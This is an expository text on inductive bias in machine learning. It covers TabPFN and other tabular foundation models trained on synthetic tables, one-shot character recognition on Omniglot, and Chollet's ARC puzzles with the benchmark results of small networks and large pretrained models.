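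It is hard in practice to tell when a source is unrelated. The solar-panel detectors' near-zero scores before fine-tuning don't show whether their features helped afterwards. Relatedness depends on what the two tasks share. Photographs of animals and of cars have edges and textures in common, but columns of blood pressures and house prices share little beyond being numbers. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, point out that the same value can mean entirely different things in two tables, whereas a word keeps much the same meaning from one document to another. Any bias that carries over between tables therefore has to be about the kinds of relationships that columns tend to have.

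### A network trained on invented tables

TabPFN, a model by Hollmann and colleagues, learns such a bias from tables that a computer program makes up. It is a prior-data fitted network, a network that learns to imitate a chosen prior. Developing and using it takes three steps.

1. **Generating tables.** The program picks the number of rows and columns and a level of difficulty, then draws a random graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. It feeds random numbers into the starting points of the graph and passes them along the arrows. Each arrow applies a small random neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts values into categories, and adds noise. The program then picks some points of the graph as the input columns and another as the column to predict, and may distort the values or round them into bins. One training run uses around 100 million such tables.
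2. **Training.** A transformer receives a table in which some rows have lost their labels, and it learns to predict those labels from the rest of the table. This happens once, and took two weeks on eight consumer-grade graphics processors.
3. **Prediction.** A user gives the finished network a real table, with both labelled and unlabelled rows. The network predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without changing any of its weights.

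The transformer has learned a procedure for learning from a table. For example, suppose that, among the synthetic tables whose labelled rows match the five oatmeal verdicts, 60% came from rule A (tasty if hot), 30% from rule B (tasty if hot and dull) and 10% from rule C (tasty if hot, or if bright and reeking). A hot, bright bowl that does not reek is tasty under rules A and C, so it was tasty in 70% of those tables. The transformer would minimize its training loss by giving this bowl a 70% chance of being tasty. A Bayesian learner whose prior was the generating program would give the same answer, which a real transformer only approximates.

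Learning the bias from synthetic tables also gets around a weakness of neural networks on tabular data. Teney and colleagues traced much of that weakness to abrupt changes, which ordinary networks learn poorly. Hollmann and colleagues found that an ordinary network failed badly on a simple step function, while TabPFN fitted both steps and smooth curves. TabPFN is also a neural network, but its bias on a new table comes mostly from the synthetic tables it was trained on, many of which contain steps.

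### Against tuned trees, by table size

For about two decades, the leading method for tabular data was gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with several versions of this method, of which CatBoost was usually the strongest, on 57 datasets of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They allowed up to four hours of tuning and rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0.

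| Task | TabPFN, default | TabPFN, tuned | CatBoost, default | CatBoost, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.752 | 0.822 |
| Predicting a number | 0.923 | 0.968 | 0.872 | 0.875 |

Without any tuning, TabPFN beat tuned CatBoost on both kinds of task and took a few seconds per dataset. The scores were rescaled, which makes small differences look large, so a comparison at different sample sizes is more informative. TabPFN did as well with half of the training rows as default CatBoost did with all of them, so on these datasets the learned prior helped about as much as doubling the sample.

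TabPFN's lead barely depended on table size within this range. When Hollmann and colleagues split the datasets into three equal groups by number of rows, its performance relative to the other methods was similar in each. They advised expecting boosted trees to do better on larger tables and when predicting quantities that jump sharply.

Later versions of TabPFN have raised the limit on table size. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, lists the largest tables on which each version gave state-of-the-art results.

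| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights (classification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (the 2025 model) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53 million |

On TabArena, a standard benchmark of 51 datasets with up to 100,000 rows, a single pass of TabPFN-3 beat every competing model, including tuned ones. Prior Labs also reports that it beat trees on 13 datasets with 100,000 to a million rows, even when the trees were tuned for eight hours.

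The claim about very large tables has not held up well. *Beyond IID* (2026) tests pretrained models on 142 datasets with 100 to a million training rows. They were the best family on tables of up to 10,000 rows and remained competitive up to 100,000, but TabPFN-3 and its rival TabICLv2 fell far behind on the 22 larger datasets. The two tests use different datasets, and *Beyond IID* also includes tuned neural networks as opponents. *Beyond IID* is more persuasive on this point because several of its researchers work at Prior Labs or helped to build the models that lost.

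Part of this decline is expected in Bayesian learning, because a prior matters less as data accumulate. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a similar trend on loan data, where TabPFN-3's relative advantage over CatBoost in predicting defaults shrank by 1.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in rows. The prior's weakening influence explains why the advantage disappears, but a pretrained model that falls far behind must also make poorer use of the additional rows, perhaps because it compresses a whole table in one pass while trees can keep adding detail.

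*Beyond IID* finds that pretrained models also clearly lose on grouped data, where the test rows come from groups that are absent from the training rows, such as patients from a new hospital. Grouping was the only property besides table size that significantly hurt these models once the researchers accounted for size. Data ordered in time, tables with many columns and columns with many categories had also looked difficult, but largely because those tables tended to be big.

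Newer models have appeared almost monthly. SAP (2026), which owns Prior Labs, released TabPFN-3.5 on 15 September, and NVIDIA (2026) presented Kumo Tabular two weeks later. In November, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reported that a broader mix of synthetic tables had put Amazon's model first among single models on TabArena. The same month, *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) found that Google's TabFM predicted changes in companies' earnings more accurately than several tree-based models, though some of those were faster.

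Results in medicine are closer. *TabBioMed* (2026) compares 21 models on 94 biomedical tables. Pretrained models reached the top five on 88 of them, but even the best model had an average rank of 8.0, so no single model was a safe choice. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports similar performance from the two approaches. For a clinic with a small table, a pretrained model is sensible to try first, but boosted trees are still worth running alongside it.

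### Assumptions inside the generator

TabPFN's designers chose how often missing values and useless columns appear in its synthetic training tables, and the network learned from those tables how to treat them. This moved hand-built assumptions out of the learner and into the program that generates its training data, much as data augmentation did for vision transformers.

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, measured how much these decisions matter. They trained the same small transformer on 40,000 synthetic tables each time, changing only the generator. They scored the results by ROC AUC, which for two classes is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

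| Generator | 21 TabArena datasets | 31 OpenML datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1: random neural networks | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL v1: adds decision trees | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICL v2: adds more mechanisms and column types | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| New generator, basic families of mechanism | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| New generator, several families within one table | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| New generator, also with missing values, distortions and shifts | 0.819 | 0.825 |

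The same transformer was barely better than guessing on the OpenML datasets when trained on data from the oldest generator, but useful when trained on data from the best ones. The architecture, which can represent almost any way of learning from a table, therefore evidently supplies little of the bias by itself. Mixing mechanisms within one table helped most, presumably because real tables combine different kinds of relationships.

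Adding everything brought no clear further gain. Bouadi and colleagues attribute this to the small training budget, which is plausible, since TabPFN trained on about 2,500 times as many tables. It also fits the countable-hypothesis bound, in which a prior that gives weight to more possibilities has less left for each. The small budget also limits what the experiment can show, because a generator that looks poor after 40,000 tables might do much better after 100 million. The researchers were also testing their own generator, though they held everything else fixed.

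The changes in TabPFN-3 follow the same pattern. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with rapid oscillations, so Prior Labs added better ones to the generator. It also added tables with spatial structure (for data that include longitude and latitude), tables whose rows are ordered in time, and tables whose test rows lie outside the range of the training rows. Each addition is an assumption about real tables that a person chose to make. The failure on grouped data probably has a similar cause, since a network is unlikely to learn to handle a new hospital if its training rarely includes one.

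In Baxter's terms, the choice of generator is close to a hyper-bias. Using a generator helps because it is easier to write a program that produces many plausible tables than a learning method that handles them all well, but people still have to decide what counts as plausible.

### Where the cost goes

A learned bias saves examples on a new task because someone has already used examples or computation on others. In the case of 10 features and 1,000 shared weights, learning the features from 1,000 tasks took 11,000 examples and saved 1,000 examples on each later task. If the source tasks have no value of their own, it takes 11 later tasks to save as many examples as were used to learn the features. If someone needed to solve the source tasks anyway, learning the features takes no extra examples.

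*Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) estimates that TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 were each pretrained on between 40 billion and more than 100 billion synthetic rows. If such a model halves the number of rows a user needs, it saves 500 rows on a table of 1,000, so it would take 80 million such tables to save 40 billion rows. Pretraining can still be worthwhile for far fewer tables, because a synthetic row takes only a little computing time, while a row in a clinical table can stand for a patient whom doctors had to recruit, treat and follow for years. Cheaper computing can therefore help a hospital that will never have more patients. Synthetic tables also contain no real outcomes to memorize, which is why Huang could test TabFM on past earnings without worrying that the outcomes were in its training data.

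Synthetic rows can contain only what their generator already holds about the world, just as the text generated by Kim and colleagues' networks contained only what the networks had already learned. Developers add real information when they check their generators against real tables. For instance, Prior Labs left 26 datasets out of one comparison because developers had used them while building earlier models. Selecting a generator by its results on real tables is a small, manual version of Baxter's procedure, with generators in place of hypothesis spaces and a few dozen datasets as the sample of tasks.

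Learning a bias from earlier tasks helps only as far as those tasks resemble the new one. Hollmann and colleagues tested this on a small scale by fine-tuning TabPFN on one set of sine curves and testing it on others with a different offset. Over 50 runs, fine-tuning helped even when the labels differed considerably, and it helped more when the two sets were closer. Because sine curves share a shape, the experiment gives little evidence about sources that have nothing in common with the target.

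Baxter's guarantee assumes the resemblance, because it covers only new tasks from the same environment as the old ones. A user with few examples has little evidence about whether a particular table belongs to that environment. Suppose someone holds back 20 of 50 patients to compare a pretrained model with one trained from scratch. An accuracy of 80% measured on 20 patients has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The comparison can expose a badly mismatched source, but a mild mismatch that lowers accuracy by 3 or 4 points would go unnoticed.

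## What works on hard tasks with only a handful of examples?

Some tests give a learner only one example of each class, or three examples of a rule. If small samples and hard problems both call for a stronger inductive bias, these tests should need the strongest. Two such tests are Omniglot, which uses handwritten characters, and ARC, a set of grid puzzles. Researchers have tried both hand-built systems and networks trained on related data on these two tests.

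### One drawing per character

Omniglot contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. In the original one-shot test, a learner sees one example each of 20 characters from the same alphabet. The MIT team's formula gives about 10¹⁴⁵ bits as the inductive bias needed, but people's error rate on the test is only 4.5%.

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a method that treats each character as a small program for drawing it. A program sets the number of strokes, assembles each stroke from short pen movements, and places it relative to the earlier ones, for example starting where the last one ended. Running the program with some random variation produces a new drawing of the same character. To classify a drawing, BPL finds the programs that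 best explain each of the 20 examples, refits them to the new drawing, and picks the character whose programs make that drawing most likely.

The researchers designed this structure of strokes, movements and relations by hand. BPL learned the rest from 964 characters in 30 other alphabets, including how many strokes are typical, which pen movements are common, and how much drawings of the same character differ. It needed both the design and the learning to reach its 3.3% error rate, which rose to 11.0% when the researchers disabled some of what it had learned about variation, and to 14.0% when they allowed only one stroke per character.

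Most people know far fewer than 30 alphabets, so Lake and colleagues also trained BPL on two smaller sets of five alphabets, averaging about 146 characters per set. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) later reported the same comparison for prototypical networks, which convert each image into a list of numbers and assign a new image to the character with the nearest list. These networks learn the conversion by training on many small one-shot tests drawn from the background characters. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) tested a network that uses attention to match the parts of two images.

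| Learner | Error with 964 background characters | Error with about 146 |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Attention network | 2.5% | 21.0% |
| Attention network, with rotated characters added | 1.8% | 4.9% |

With fewer background characters, BPL performed almost as well, while the prototypical network's error more than doubled and the attention network's rose eightfold. This supports the claim about small samples well if "sample" means the characters a learner has seen before the test.

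BPL had an advantage because it learned from recordings of the pen as well as from images. When Polis and Ilin trained their network on the strokes as sequences of points, its error with five alphabets rose to 55%. They suspect that the network lacked the tolerance to shifts that convolution provides for images. The recordings therefore help BPL largely because its designers built the concept of a stroke into it.

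For the result in the last row of the table, Polis and Ilin rotated every background character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted each rotated version as a new character. This gave the network four times as many characters to train on and nearly closed the gap with BPL.

Only the last step of this process is "one-shot", because the learner has already seen 19,280 drawings (20 of each of 964 characters) before the test begins. Zou and Kurtz (2024) tried to do without this training in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*. Their method fits ten overlapping blobs to the ink of a drawing, scatters extra points inside the blobs, and chooses the character whose points overlap best with those of the new drawing. Apart from two settings tuned on held-out characters, it learns nothing beforehand. It chose correctly 71.0% of the time when all 20 candidate characters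 came from one alphabet, compared with 5% for guessing.

More specific knowledge about writing helps a great deal. *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) describes a hand-designed method that splits characters into strokes, fits a curve to each stroke and measures the distance between the curves. It reached 92.25% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for a 2015 neural network trained on the background characters and many altered copies of them.

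Neural networks have since caught up when they have many characters to learn from. *Local Contrast Learning* (2018) reports 98.92% accuracy on the original test with 964 characters, and Polis and Ilin got every answer right once their network could assume that the 20 new drawings showed 20 different characters. The test has only 400 drawings and BPL got about 13 wrong, so the differences among the best methods are small. Many later papers use an easier test that mixes alphabets and supplies up to 4,800 background characters, counting rotated ones. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) lists a 2022 method's 98.7% as the best recent one-shot result with 20 characters. BPL keeps a clear lead only with five alphabets and no rotated copies. It can also draw new examples of a character, which a network trained only to classify cannot do, and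 judges could barely tell its drawings from human ones.

### Chollet's definition of difficulty

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) offers a way to count what a learner brings to a test. Write H(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is available for free. The generalization difficulty of a task is

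H(S | T) / H(S)

where T is the shortest program that performs perfectly in training and S is the shortest program that performs well enough in the test. If S takes 1,000 bits, and someone who already has T needs 200 more bits to write it, the difficulty is 0.2. (Chollet describes the ratio in words as the fraction that T explains, but the formula gives the fraction that T leaves unexplained.)

A task's difficulty is zero if the simplest program that fits the training examples also passes the test. Chollet gives a harder example with two training points on a line, −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. About the shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". It fails on a new point at −0.1 whose label is true, while a longer program that copies the label of the nearest training point succeeds. This is a reason not to rely on simplicity alone, though if the new label had been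 false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

Chollet uses the same kind of ratio for a learner's priors, P, the share of S that its initial state already explains, and for its experience, E, the relevant new information it receives in training. Leaving aside how he weights tasks and levels of skill, a learner's intelligence is the average over many tasks of

difficulty / (P + E)

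Difficulty here is also measured relative to the learner's initial state, so a task has a difficulty of 0 for a learner with the answer built in, and that learner gets no credit for solving it. Knowledge from hand-built structure and knowledge from earlier training count toward P in the same way, so the formula doesn't show which source of bias is better. The formula can't be applied directly, because no general method can find the length of the shortest program.

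### Grid puzzles with three examples

Chollet therefore wrote a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1), meant to hold priors and experience roughly constant. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from pairs of coloured input and output grids, 3.3 pairs on average. The solver then gets a new input grid and must choose the output grid's size and get every cell right. Grids use up to ten colours and measure up to 30 × 30 cells.

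In one puzzle, each input contains a red object and a blue object set apart. In the output, the red object has moved towards the blue one until they touch. Most people see this almost at once, but only because they already think of a patch of red cells as one thing that can move and stop on contact. Without such assumptions, all 10⁹⁰ possible colourings of a typical 9 × 10 output grid would be consistent with the demonstrations.

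Chollet limited the assumptions to ones about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, which a theory in developmental psychology holds that people are born with or acquire very early. He wrote 400 puzzles for training and 600 for evaluation, and kept 200 of the evaluation puzzles private. He varied the puzzles so much that practice on some should help little with others. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the average online worker solves 77% of the public evaluation puzzles.

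### A new network for every puzzle

CompressARC, from Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), tries to learn from three examples alone. For each puzzle, it trains a new network of 76,000 weights from random starting values, using only that puzzle. The network turns random numbers into the complete set of grids, including the missing answer. Training minimizes roughly the number of bits needed to specify those numbers and correct the network's mistakes on the known grids. The missing grid adds no bits for corrections, so the network can fill it in any way. The answer is whatever the network produces there while describing the other grids in few bits.

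CompressARC solved 80 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles (20%), taking about 20 minutes on each. Liao and Gu also trained an ordinary image network, a U-Net, on the same demonstrations, and it solved 3 (0.75%). CompressARC's result suggests that looking for the simplest program that fits the demonstrations works on a fair number of puzzles if simplicity is measured in a suitable language, although Chollet had written that he did not expect such a program to generalize well.

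Liao and Gu built that language by hand. Their network treats a task the same way however its examples are ordered, its colours swapped, or its grids rotated or reflected. It has layers that sum values along a row or column, shift a pattern by one cell, or keep a running maximum across the grid. It stores information about colours, rows and examples separately, which makes it easy to represent a rule such as "each column has its own colour". The U-Net lacks these features, but it was also trained with a different objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

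Liao and Gu used the 400 training puzzles to decide which layers to include in CompressARC. They did not train its weights on those puzzles, but they learned from them what ARC puzzles are like. This is also experience of related tasks, though a count of training examples leaves it out. Hand-written knowledge can go further without a neural network. According to Liao and Gu, a search through combinations of hand-coded rules has solved 40% of a private set of ARC puzzles.

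### What "1,000 examples" meant

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents HRM, a network of 27 million weights that solves hard puzzles after training on "just 1000 examples". Its developers at Sapient, a Singapore laboratory, attributed this to its brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning module directs a fast one that does the work. HRM scored about 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

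ARC Prize, the foundation that runs competitions on these puzzles, analysed the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The 1,000 training examples were 960 whole puzzles, containing some 3,000 pairs of grids. These were the 400 training puzzles, 160 from a similar collection, and the demonstrations from the 400 evaluation puzzles on which the developers then tested the model. HRM trained on up to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with the grids rotated, reflected or recoloured, for as many as 3 million pairs. The training data did not include the answers to the evaluation puzzles, so this was not cheating.

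HRM also receives only the new grid and a number identifying the puzzle when it answers, not the puzzle's demonstrations. It must have stored the rule for that number in its weights during training, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose demonstrations it did not train on.

ARC Prize then changed one part at a time.

| Change | Effect on the public score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of equal size instead of the two modules | about 5 points lower |
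| One round of refining the answer instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes over the answer instead of one | score doubles |
| Training on the 400 evaluation puzzles only | falls from 41% to 31% |
| 300 altered versions per puzzle instead of 1,000 | almost none |
| 30 altered versions per puzzle | within 4% of the best score |

HRM's hierarchy contributed little. Most of the gain came from repeatedly feeding the model's own draft answer back to it, especially during training, and from the altered copies of puzzles. Feeding the draft back assumes that applying the same correction many times can produce a solution. The copies assume that a puzzle's rule stays the same when the puzzle is rotated or its colours are changed, an assumption that CompressARC builds into its layers. Surprisingly, 30 copies were nearly enough, even though reordering ten colours gives 3.6 million versions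 of a puzzle. However, HRM could also learn about colour swaps from 959 other puzzles.

HRM lost only 10 of its 41 points without the training puzzles and the extra collection. ARC Prize guesses that training on each evaluation puzzle separately would bring HRM down to about CompressARC's level, but did not test this. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), the network from *Less is More* that solves Sudoku by reusing two layers, dropped HRM's hierarchy. It uses one network of 7 million weights to alternately update a scratchpad and a draft answer. Trained on about as many puzzles as HRM, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Adding more scratchpads lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 77.6% in one test from the work on TRM, cited in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026).

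### Large pretrained models

ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, has puzzles that roughly 75% of individual participants solve. Small and large networks both did poorly on it at first. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, a large language model trained to reason at length, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and it treats scores below 5% as probably noise. By November 2026 the best large models had nearly solved both versions, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The table's scores for small networks are on public puzzles, which were easier for HRM than hidden ones, while its scores for large models are on hidden puzzles.

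| System | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | the target puzzle | 20% | about 4% |
| HRM | 960 puzzles and altered copies | 41% | 2% (hidden puzzles) |
| TRM | about 1,000 puzzles and altered copies | 45% | 8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (NVIDIA) | broad pretraining | 22.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | broad pretraining | 94.5% | 78.1% |
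| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | broad pretraining | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | broad pretraining | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Unlike Liao and Gu's CompressARC, the large models have no knowledge of grids built into their architecture. They learned about objects, counting and symmetry from enormous collections of text and other data, and from further training on problems with checkable answers. Their developers do not publish how many of those problems were ARC-like puzzles. Chollet's public puzzles have been online since 2019, and a hidden test set rules out memorized answers but not practice on similar puzzles. Chollet wanted a test on which nobody could "buy" a high score with unlimited training data, and the results in the table are some evidence that he did not fully succeed.

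But broad pretraining is not enough by itself. NVIDIA's model did worse than TRM on both versions, although it is far larger and learned from vastly more data. Some of the difference between pretrained models probably comes from how well they use computation during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) likens a reasoning model's written steps to the refinement loops of the small networks. It reports that on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and its Deep Think version used 138,000.

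The middle ground is to train a pretrained model further on the puzzles. SOAR fine-tunes an openly available language model on the model's own attempts to write programs that solve them. ARC Prize reports that it reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-made programming language for grids. It beat TRM and every hand-built system in this comparison, though the largest models beat them by much more.

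### Counting experience inside the test

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the demonstrations with turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to learn the goal and how the game works by acting, so the test can measure how much experience a solver needs. People can solve every game. ARC Prize counted the moves of about 500 members of the public and used the median for each level as the human baseline.

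On the *Results* page, GPT-6.2 scores 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which did well on the older versions, scores 5.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its earlier reasoning. With that software, the model needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

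A large pretrained model can now learn an unfamiliar game from less experience of that game than a typical person needs. This comparison is closer to what Chollet wanted to measure than a score on fixed puzzles is, because the experience (E in his formula) is small and can be counted in moves. Prior knowledge (P) is still unknown. The count starts at the first move, so it leaves out the games a person has played since childhood and everything in a model's training data.
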